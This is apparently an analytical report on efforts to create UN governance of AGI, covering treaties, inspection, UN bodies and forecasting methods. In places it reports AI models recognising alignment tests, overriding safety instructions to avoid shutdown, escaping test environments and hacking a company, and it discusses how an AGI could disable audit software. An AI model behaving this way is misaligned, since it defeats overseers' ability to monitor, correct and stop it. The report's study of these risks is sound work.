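| IAEA statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
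| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

The UN Scientific Panel took less time to create than any of these. The Assembly created it within a year of an advisory body's recommendation in September 2024, according to UN News (2025). But it only advises, and it needed no treaty.

In his November 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn wanted the Assembly session, the agency and national licensing within three years. This is much faster than he had estimated in 2023, but the first three cases suggest that it is possible, though ambitious. However, the quick agreements required less of countries. The climate convention set no binding limits, and the IAEA did not get its main power to inspect all of a country's nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. An AGI agency could probably exist by 2030, but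 one with a right to inspect laboratories might take much longer. Starting with a provisional organisation could save time. ICAO's provisional organisation began work in 1945, two years before the ICAO treaty came into force.

The Kyoto Protocol was slow to take effect partly because it needed ratification by rich countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the rich world's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it. Negotiators of an AGI convention would also have to choose whether it could take effect without the largest countries. Requiring the United States and China to ratify would let either one block the convention, but if it took effect without them, it might not cover the most advanced AGIs.

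### Would the great powers accept it?

No UN procedure can force the United States or China to join. Like Bengio in Phase 1, Glenn points to the Cold War's nuclear treaties, which he attributes to shared fear of an arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in 1967, and most other countries joined later. But the treaty let both of them keep their weapons, while an AGI treaty would have to restrain the countries leading AGI development.

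A deal between the two countries that others could join later may therefore be more realistic than a text that 193 governments write together. The United States may also prefer a group of its own. Chesterman and Hall note that Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum in July 2026, and they object to leaving AI's future to a few companies or powerful states. A forum that excluded China would also leave out one of the two countries in the race.

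If one or both stayed out, other countries would still have some influence. One Delphi participant thought trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research than individual countries did. The European Union, for instance, could refuse to let its companies use an uncertified AGI. This would cost the developer money without stopping it from building the system.

The Delphi's rules exempted military AGI, an exemption that could make the treaty ineffective. Aviation rules can exempt military aircraft because fighter jets and airliners are different machines, but the same AGI could plan both deliveries and bombing campaigns. A government could therefore protect almost any project from inspection by calling it military. One participant suggested a parallel military programme under the Security Council, but the Council's five permanent members, who include the United States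 and China, could veto any action against themselves.

The treaty would make more sense if it applied to how developers train an AGI, whoever pays for it, and let governments keep some of its later military uses secret. Governments would still have to reveal how large and capable their systems were, which no military will like. Without a rule like this, the treaty would mainly cover the laboratories that are already easiest to see.

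### Can anyone check?

The licensing system would first require proof of safety, which nobody can yet provide for a general-purpose AI. The AGI Panel wrote that developers had no viable way to prevent the worst risks with high confidence. It also cited findings that one model, Claude 3.7, often recognised when researchers were testing its alignment. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so passing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

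Taken literally, the rule would ban AGI until research improves. Some supporters would welcome that, but governments should know they are agreeing to a ban. The alternative is to accept strong evidence instead of proof, as aviation regulators do, and to release a system in stages with limited powers. That is more practical, but it leaves some chance of a disaster, and the treaty would have to specify how much is acceptable.

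Inspection is also difficult because an AGI is a file that someone can copy in minutes. A Delphi participant pointed out that international controls have often failed even for things people can physically examine, such as landmines and chemical weapons. The computers that train an AGI are easier to find, because the largest models need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, compare a data centre's power use with its records, and interview its staff. They would have a fair chance of detecting a huge secret training run but far less chance of finding a stolen copy running in an ordinary data centre, so security at the laboratories matters as much as inspection.

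The plan to put audit software inside every AGI has a more basic flaw. If all AGIs contain the same UN program, a mistake in it would affect them all, and a hacker who could send out a false update might gain access to every one. An AGI that can edit its own code might disable the program. Participants also noted that criminals would leave the software out.

Monitoring an AGI from outside would be safer than relying on software inside it, because external equipment would be harder for the AGI to tamper with. This equipment could record what the system sends, how much computing it uses and which other systems it contacts, and could cut its connections if necessary. Different countries could use different equipment, so that one flaw would not disable all of it. External monitoring would, however, reveal less about the AGI's reasoning than internal software might.

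### Who would control the agency?

An agency that could read any AGI's code, switch it off and cut off its developer's electricity would be extremely powerful. Whoever captured it could disable their rivals' systems and keep their own. Even an honest agency would attract spies. One participant wanted the operators to have high pay, secure jobs, and protection for themselves and their families against threats and bribes.

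Dividing the powers would reduce the danger. Another participant proposed that national agencies have access to the code and report to the UN, an arrangement many governments would also find easier to accept. A third wanted the UN to act only where citizens and states could not regulate themselves. The treaty could also assign inspection and punishment to different bodies, and make its rules expire unless members renewed them.

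Checks like these take time, and an AGI escaping control might leave little. One solution is to require less agreement for a temporary pause than for longer-lasting measures. For example, a single national regulator could pause an AGI in its own territory for a few days, while a longer shutdown or a ban on chip deliveries would need a large majority of the agency's members. Governments might still misuse short pauses to harm foreign competitors, so the treaty should require a regulator to publish its reasons and pay compensation if it had none.

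## What has the campaign at the United Nations achieved?

By early December 2026, Glenn's campaign had reached several senior people at the United Nations and won the backing of a council of former General Assembly presidents, but it had not won a decision from governments. No country appears to have publicly requested the special session on AGI that Glenn has wanted since 2024. The Assembly has since set up AI bodies, but the campaign can claim little credit for them.

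### The Secretary-General's request

The Project's best opening at the UN came before the campaign began and concerned foresight in general. In September 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the next 25 years of international cooperation. His office then asked the Project to find out what futurists thought of it, according to *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (Mindplex, 2023), an article by a participant. The Project ran a Real-Time Delphi in 2022, and 189 people from 54 countries gave substantive answers.

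The panel assessed five of Guterres's proposals: a Summit of the Future, a UN Futures Lab, regular reports on global risks, an envoy for future generations, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence. More than half of the panel thought the Futures Lab was the most critical for improving global foresight. Glenn argued that only the UN could enforce a global agreement on AGI, a subject that *Our Common Agenda* had neglected.

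Governments held the summit in September 2024 and approved the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that later led to the UN Scientific Panel. There is little reason to credit the Delphi with any of this, because Guterres had proposed the summit before he asked for comments on it. Futurists were also likely to approve of a plan to bring more of them into the UN. But his request for comments does show that his office knew of the Project and thought its network worth consulting.

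### An open letter and an expert panel

Two weeks before the summit, the Project and two academic societies sent an open letter, with 230 signatories from politics, business and universities, to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. The *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (The Millennium Project, 2024) called for a special session at which governments would create a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention on AI, with separate sections on narrow AI and AGI. The convention might later lead to an agency.

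Yang does not appear to have replied in public. The letter came too late to affect the summit, since governments had been negotiating the Compact for months. Yang also could not have granted the request alone, because an Assembly president can raise a subject and hold informal meetings about it but needs the members' support to schedule a special session. Presidents serve for one year, so the campaign has had to start again with a new one every September.

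The campaign had more success with former presidents of the General Assembly. Their Council of Presidents met in Seoul in 2024 under Han Seung-soo, a former prime minister of South Korea, and issued the Seoul Declaration, which called for a panel of experts to advise the General Assembly on the transition to AGI. A Korean article linked in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (Di Berardo, 2025) dates the declaration to October and mentions that Han had invited Glenn to South Korea.

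The Council asked this AGI Panel to identify the risks and opportunities of AGI, leave present-day AI aside, and avoid repeating the work of UNESCO, the OECD and others. According to the extract from the declaration on David Wood's blog, dw2, the Council also asked the panel to "stress the urgency" of the subject. The panel was therefore partly following the Council's instructions when it concluded that action was urgent.

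Han appointed nine members, including Glenn as chair. The best known were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio (Canada) and Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States). The others were Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), Lan Xue (China), Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), Renan Araujo (Brazil), Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea) and José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica).

Bengio and Russell brought a scientific reputation that the Project could not have supplied by itself. But at least six of the panel's nine members, including Glenn, had some connection with the Project's work or its funders. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had been among the 55 thinkers in Phase 1, Todorova chairs a Node, and Villalobos has been associated with the Future of Life Institute, one of the study's funders.

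### What authority does the Council have?

The Council dates from 1992 and resumed its meetings in October 2022. Wood compares it to Britain's House of Lords, where retired politicians are often wiser than they were in office. But unlike the Lords, which can amend and delay laws, the Council can only advise the Assembly.

The *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) was also more cautious about AGI than the campaign was. The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly produced it at a meeting on 8 and 9 April 2025, which a record 14 former presidents attended. They welcomed the AGI Panel's interim report, asked the panel to finish it, and wanted Han to send the final version to Yang for "consideration and further action". They did not ask for a special session on AGI, although they supported one to mark the UN's 80th anniversary. AGI takes up one paragraph of the four-page declaration,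 most of which deals with Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

Slovakia, which had hosted the meeting, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the declaration, so it has a UN document number, A/79/885. Governments often circulate letters this way, and a number does not mean that the UN agrees with the contents. Slovakia's diplomat sent the declaration with a covering letter, but Slovakia did not endorse the paragraph on AGI.

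According to the same document, the Council was still trying in April 2025 to become a permanent observer at the Assembly. Its members hoped the Assembly would invite them before the session ended that September. Observers can attend meetings and usually speak, but cannot vote.

The warning in the final report came from nine experts appointed by a group of former office-holders, but news coverage attributed it to the United Nations. NDTV's headline was *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, and Oneindia's was *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action*. Both outlets also named the Council, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that governments or UN officials had issued the warning. The Project made the mistake easy by calling the former office-holders' group the "UN Council of Presidents".

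### The report, a dinner and a second letter

The AGI Panel published its report in May 2025. Its members warned of systems that nobody could bring back under control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and human extinction. They also warned that AGI's potential benefits could be lost. They recommended a General Assembly session to consider an observatory, a certification system, a convention and a feasibility study.

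Di Berardo, the Project's communications director, announced on 28 May that the report had gone to the President of the Assembly and that official UN briefings were expected within months. She asked readers to pass the report to their foreign ministries. The Project's Nodes translated it, and by November it was available in nine languages. Wood welcomed the report but doubted that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention to AGI. He also told readers to lobby their foreign ministries, which was sensible because only governments could vote for a session.

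That September, Glenn spent a week in New York during the Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. Glenn (2025) says in *Mini Trip Report* that he and Todorova discussed the recommendations with members of the Council. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, then joined them for dinner, where they discussed AGI and the idea that the new UN Scientific Panel should have a working group on it. At another meeting, a member of the panel's staff expressed interest in working with the Project. Glenn also spoke at two conferences, one of them attended by many former heads of government, and met Bengio, Xue and several others individually. He wrote that arrangements were under way to brief member states.

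This was an impressive week for the head of such a small organisation, but Glenn is the main source for it, and he reports no promise from Baerbock. In slides from that November, he said the dinner also covered UN reform and the next Secretary-General. He was still asking readers to write to their presidents and foreign ministers. The Project's review of the year mentioned briefings at UN side events, which organisations can hold without a decision by the Assembly.

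The campaign's next public appeal came through the Club of Rome, an international group best known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) dates the letter to 16 March. The signatories wrote to Baerbock, Guterres, the UN's technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* contains three requests:

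- a special session on AGI;
- a working group on AGI governance within the UN Scientific Panel;
- the immediate distribution of the AGI Panel's report to member states, with a briefing that Baerbock's office would arrange.

Ten months after the Project announced that the report had reached the Assembly's president, 43 supporters, including Glenn, asked for it to be distributed and for a briefing. They evidently believed that most governments had not received it through official channels.

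Those 43 were a narrower group than the 230 of 2024. Many held posts in the Club of Rome or its national associations, and others worked on sustainability, economics or futures research. The economist Kate Raworth was one of the better known. At least three besides Glenn had worked with the Project before: Barry Hughes had helped calculate its index, Sirkka Heinonen had presented its Phase 1 findings in Finland, and Ibon Zugasti had represented it at conferences. They could speak with authority about slow political responses to global dangers, but few could tell Baerbock more about AI than she might learn from the Scientific Panel.

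The signatories also underestimated that panel's speed. They expected it to need several months to get organised and a full year to produce initial results, but it published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after the letter.

There was little visible reaction outside the signatories' own circles. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) supported the call for a special session, but it appeared on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, which lists Glenn as an adviser.

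In May 2026, Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents again. His closing slide listed topics to discuss, including the special session, which member states had yet to request, and "More Club of Rome letters?". Another topic was the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, which Glenn hoped would set up a committee with AGI experts to write model laws for national licensing. According to his earlier slides, the union and 70 parliamentary delegations had agreed in September 2023 to cooperate on AGI regulations. If they did, the agreement had not produced even a drafting committee nearly three years later. One advantage of working through parliaments rather than the Assembly is that a single parliament can pass a licensing law without waiting for the others.

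### What governments did instead

The resolution of 26 August 2025 that created the UN Scientific Panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments discuss the subject. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, records that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States cast the only vote against a different resolution that day, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

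Both bodies originated outside the campaign. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed them in 2024, and the Global Digital Compact took up the idea. The AGI Panel's report, published three months before the resolution, treated the Scientific Panel as an already planned body that an AGI observatory could draw on.

The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Bengio became co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He is the strongest link between the campaign and the UN's official work on AI, but as one of the world's most prominent AI scientists, he would have been an obvious choice even without the campaign.

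Bengio's new position did not lead to the working group Glenn wanted. Bengio and Ressa briefed the Assembly on 19 June. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio listed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and none was on AGI. He said the groups came from the panel as a whole and covered the themes its members thought most pressing for policy.

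Glenn's May slides attribute a franker explanation to Bengio, that some members resisted discussing loss of control. He reportedly said that the resistance came from "ordinary academics" as well as people with ties to the AI industry, and that he expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. The slides are the only source for the remark, which reads like a private message, though the list of working groups is consistent with it.

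The prediction was too gloomy. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the preliminary report warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases in which they have not. Rudaw adds that some systems overrode their own safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, also lists losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems among the panel's concerns.

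The panel therefore covered Glenn's main worry without a separate group on AGI, although its wording was a compromise. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The panel also came close to Glenn's argument about lead time. The official United Nations summary (2026) says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Glenn concludes from much the same problem that governments should start negotiating a treaty. The panel cannot draw that conclusion, because its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

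Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres asked governments to put safety first in any agreement and to adopt a pledge on protecting children. He also wanted AI companies to disclose their use of energy and water, and announced that more than 20 countries supported a network to help poorer ones develop AI skills. Bengio told delegates that advanced models could deceive people and recognise when somebody was testing them. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

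### September 2026

Two months later, AI was one of the main subjects at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 national and other statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

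The debate drew much of its force from an accident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the incident as the Assembly opened. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarises the brief's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

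The brief is the closest thing so far to the AGI observatory that Glenn's panel asked for. It took about two months and dealt with an incident that was already public, so it was hardly an early warning. But it shows the existing panel can respond to events between its annual reports.

On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council heard from Bengio and the heads of three companies. One briefer had already mentioned loss of control at a more general debate on AI a year earlier, according to a United Nations summary. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), except for the licences, which come from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

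| Speaker | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | A shared definition of AI incidents and a way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licences for the most advanced AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; rapid incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common safety tests |
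| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did; more open-source AI |

Much of this overlaps with the AGI Panel's recommendations, particularly on certification and licensing. But the speakers proposed separate steps that governments could take one at a time, and in these reports none of them proposed an AGI convention, an AGI agency or a special session.

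The United States opposed even a general move in that direction. In June, a senior State Department official had rejected a global framework and proposed partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

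China was more favourable. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that it does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Neither position amounts to support for Glenn's proposals, because a country can favour UN oversight in general and still refuse to let inspectors examine its laboratories.

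The two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Glenn had spoken in July of quiet moves towards an agreement between them, and he was right that they were willing to talk. But a deal on incidents does not limit the race. Britain also plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards. Both efforts would bypass the General Assembly.

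### How much of this is the campaign's doing?

Glenn clearly gained access at the UN. The UN document from Bratislava independently confirms that the Council appointed the AGI Panel and welcomed its interim work. The only evidence for the dinner with Baerbock is Glenn's word and a photograph, but he had little reason to invent an event with so many guests. The Project has also stayed in contact with the Council for well over a year, which few organisations of its size could manage.

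It is much harder to show that these contacts changed what anyone else at the UN talked about. Baerbock, for example, discussed AGI over dinner at the start of her year in office. When she opened the Assembly's briefing the next June, she spoke about disinformation, hate speech, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that had reportedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide, but did not mention AGI or loss of control. In Geneva she again concentrated on deepfakes. She may have raised AGI in private, but in public she prioritized the harms AI was already causing.

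Governments have not adopted the Project's vocabulary either. The Security Council met to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models available at the time. The term suits diplomats because some models are always the most advanced, whereas a meeting on AGI might begin with an argument about whether AGI exists. Glenn's concern about losing control has reached the top of the UN's agenda without his case for treating AGI as a separate subject.

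There are also better explanations for the attention AI received. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributes it to incidents in which AI escaped human control and to warnings by company insiders. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Altman was among those who backed him. Diplomats had an obvious reason to listen when the people building the technology said it might become too dangerous. Altman had also said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, which Glenn quoted in his May slides. A remark like that from Altman probably reached more governments than the AGI Panel's report did.

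Other outsiders were lobbying the UN too. In September 2025, the week Glenn dined with Baerbock, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Ressa announced it at the UN, months before she became co-chair of the Scientific Panel. The request was easier to understand than a four-part plan for AGI, and its supporters were more famous, but governments still seem very unlikely to meet the deadline, which is less than a month away.

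Bengio's role makes it harder to give the Project credit. His call for licences at the Security Council matches the recommendation of the AGI Panel, of which he was a member, but he was already among the best-known advocates of AI regulation when Glenn's study began. He more likely lent the campaign his influence than took his ideas from it. The Project may still have helped by putting him, Russell and Xue in front of former Assembly presidents, who might not otherwise have heard from them.

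The United Nations has adopted no decisions that can be credited to the campaign. By early December 2026, the Assembly had not scheduled a session on AGI, started negotiating a convention or commissioned a study of an agency, and the Scientific Panel had not created the working group.

American opposition only partly explains why there has been no special session. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, has enough votes to force a session by itself, but it has other priorities. When the Assembly created the Scientific Panel, Iraq, speaking for the group, stressed help with building AI skills and a fair say in the rules. Governments that worry about being left out of AI altogether may not lead a campaign to restrain its most advanced forms.

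The AGI Panel recommended sharing AGI's benefits fairly, which might appeal to these countries, but the campaign's letters focus much more on extinction and loss of control. The campaign has also directed much of its effort at the Assembly's presidents, former presidents and the Club of Rome, none of whom can vote there. It would probably gain more from one government willing to draft a resolution and look for co-sponsors than from another letter.

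Persuading the countries that attend the next Global Dialogue to put AGI on the agenda would be easier than winning a special session, because the meeting is already scheduled. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the campaign will be dealing with a new Secretary-General by the time of the Dialogue. His successor could give AGI more prominence but would still need governments to ask for a special session.

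## How do foresight methods compare with those of existential-risk research?

The Millennium Project is one of many groups that have warned governments about AGI. Researchers who specialise in existential risk, most of them at universities and small non-profits, study the same danger. They publish probabilities, score forecasts against events and test AI models for dangerous abilities, whereas futures researchers are more likely to recruit a wide panel, collect its members' reasons for their views and write scenarios.

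A government should trust different methods depending on whether it wants to find out which rules people would accept, estimate the chance of a disaster, or work out how the disaster would unfold.

### Two surveys on AGI policy

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey by seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. About six months before the Project's Delphi opened in 2023, they asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do.

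| | Schuett and colleagues | The Project's Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2023 | 26 April to 8 May | 15 November to 31 December |
| Invited | 92 people, chosen individually | Unknown number, mostly through Nodes |
| Answered | 51 (55%) | About 225 |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 25 | None among the named participants |
| Rated | 50 practices for companies | 41 rules and five institutions |
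| Scale | Five points, plus "I don't know" | Up to 10 |
| Counted as support | "Somewhat" or "strongly" agree | A rating of 9 or 10 |
| Typical support | 85% (average) | 51% (median rule) |
| Asked for reasons | No | Yes |

The gap between 85% and 51% comes largely from how the answers were counted. The results are close if only the top answers count in both surveys. A majority strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 practices (56%), and a majority gave a 9 or 10 to 21 of the 41 rules (51%). This comparison is much fairer than the headline figures, although "strongly agree" is not quite the same as a 9.

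Vague wording probably also raised agreement, since few people oppose "safety restrictions" when the restrictions are unspecified. Only 4.5% of all ratings in the British survey expressed disagreement, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the statements were abstract.

The two panels differed most on outside scrutiny. Third-party audits of AI models were among the most popular practices in the British survey, with 98% agreement, but only 47% of the Delphi's raters gave top ratings to unannounced third-party inspections. A company that commissions an audit can usually choose the auditor and the date, but it has less control over an unannounced inspection. The 98% agreement is therefore not evidence that companies would accept the inspections Glenn wants.

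Company staff on average supported the 50 practices more strongly than academics or people from think tanks and non-profits did, which is surprising, since the practices would restrict their own employers. But they were much less supportive than academics of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, averaging 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics. With 25 company staff and 13 academics, this difference was not statistically significant.

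Schuett and colleagues can report what share of a defined group of specialists answered and what the people nearest to the technology thought, which the Project cannot. They also published their analysis plan in advance. They offered an "I don't know" option, and a quarter of those asked about "enterprise risk management" chose it, presumably because many had never heard of it. The Project published no such breakdown for its rules.

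The Delphi has advantages over the British survey. Its participants explained their ratings, while the survey contains no explanations. The survey's statements were also about what companies should do by themselves, so it offers little help in choosing an international institution. The British researchers acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and recruitment through Nodes has the same fault.

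The British survey is the better evidence for a company or a national regulator choosing safety practices. The Delphi covers more of the questions that diplomats drafting a treaty would have, but its answers are weaker, and neither survey shows what governments would sign.

### Asking for a probability

GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the chance of human extinction from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, and often ask people for their own estimates instead.

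The largest such exercise is a survey of AI researchers run in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

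The answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Even so, 69 years is a long time for adoption to take when machines are better than people at every task, and some respondents probably had not thought the two questions through together.

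Answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers put a similar question to the audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about extinction already.

A tournament gives people more time and a reason to be careful. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They made their own forecasts, joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their answers. The process resembled a Delphi study, but the organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

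The experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed about most of the risks, and their largest disagreement was about AI. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

Months of argument hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant events, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In the 1964 Delphi, by contrast, opinions usually moved closer together. The two exercises differ too much for a comparison to explain why, but the XPT shows that capable people with money at stake can exchange reasons and still disagree.

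The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They asked separately about slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results.

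| Source | Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date given | 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | Experts | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

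These figures are not directly comparable because they are answers to four different questions. A campaigner who quoted the 10% as the experts' estimate of the risk from AI would leave out the condition attached to it. LEAP's organisers made a similar mistake when they launched the panel in 2025. They had asked members to predict what share of the panel would later say each scenario had come true, but reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A member certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario could answer 23% while thinking that scenario had no chance of coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

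### How to score a forecast

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If $x$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$B=(x-o)^2$$

and lower scores are better.

Suppose Farah and Goran each forecast ten events. Farah gives every event an 80% chance and Goran gives every event 60%. If eight of the ten happen, Farah scores 0.04 on each of those and 0.64 on each of the other two, an average of 0.16. Goran averages 0.20, and lower is better, so Farah wins. If only six happen, Farah averages 0.28 and Goran 0.24. Someone who knew nothing about the events and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than Farah's score.

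Exaggerating does not help. If the true chance of an event is $p$, the average score that a forecaster can expect is

$$(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $x=p$. The best strategy is therefore to report what one really believes.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists two skills that a good score reflects, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Resolution means giving higher chances to the events that happen than to those that don't. In the first example, Farah is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she could not tell which eight events would happen.

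*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.111 on ForecastBench, a collection of real forecasting questions, while the public's scored 0.145 (lower is better). The AI system described in the paper matched the superforecasters, though its developers call the benchmark relatively easy. The Project has no comparable record for its panellists, who mostly rated policies in 2023.

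### When nobody is left to keep score

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction. If people are still alive in 2101, the XPT's median superforecaster, who gave a 1% chance of extinction, will have a Brier score of 0.0001 on that question, and the median expert, who gave 6%, will have 0.0036. Anyone who said 0% will have a perfect score of 0. If people are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The lowest estimate therefore gets the best score whenever scoring is possible, even if the danger was large and humanity was lucky.

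Humanity's survival through the century would not settle the argument either. Someone who initially found extinction-risk estimates of 1% and 6% equally credible should then favour the lower one by only 51 to 49, because both forecasters had expected survival.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. The simplest is to check the same people's short-run forecasts, and 38 of the XPT's 172 questions now have answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

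Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a forecaster's accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

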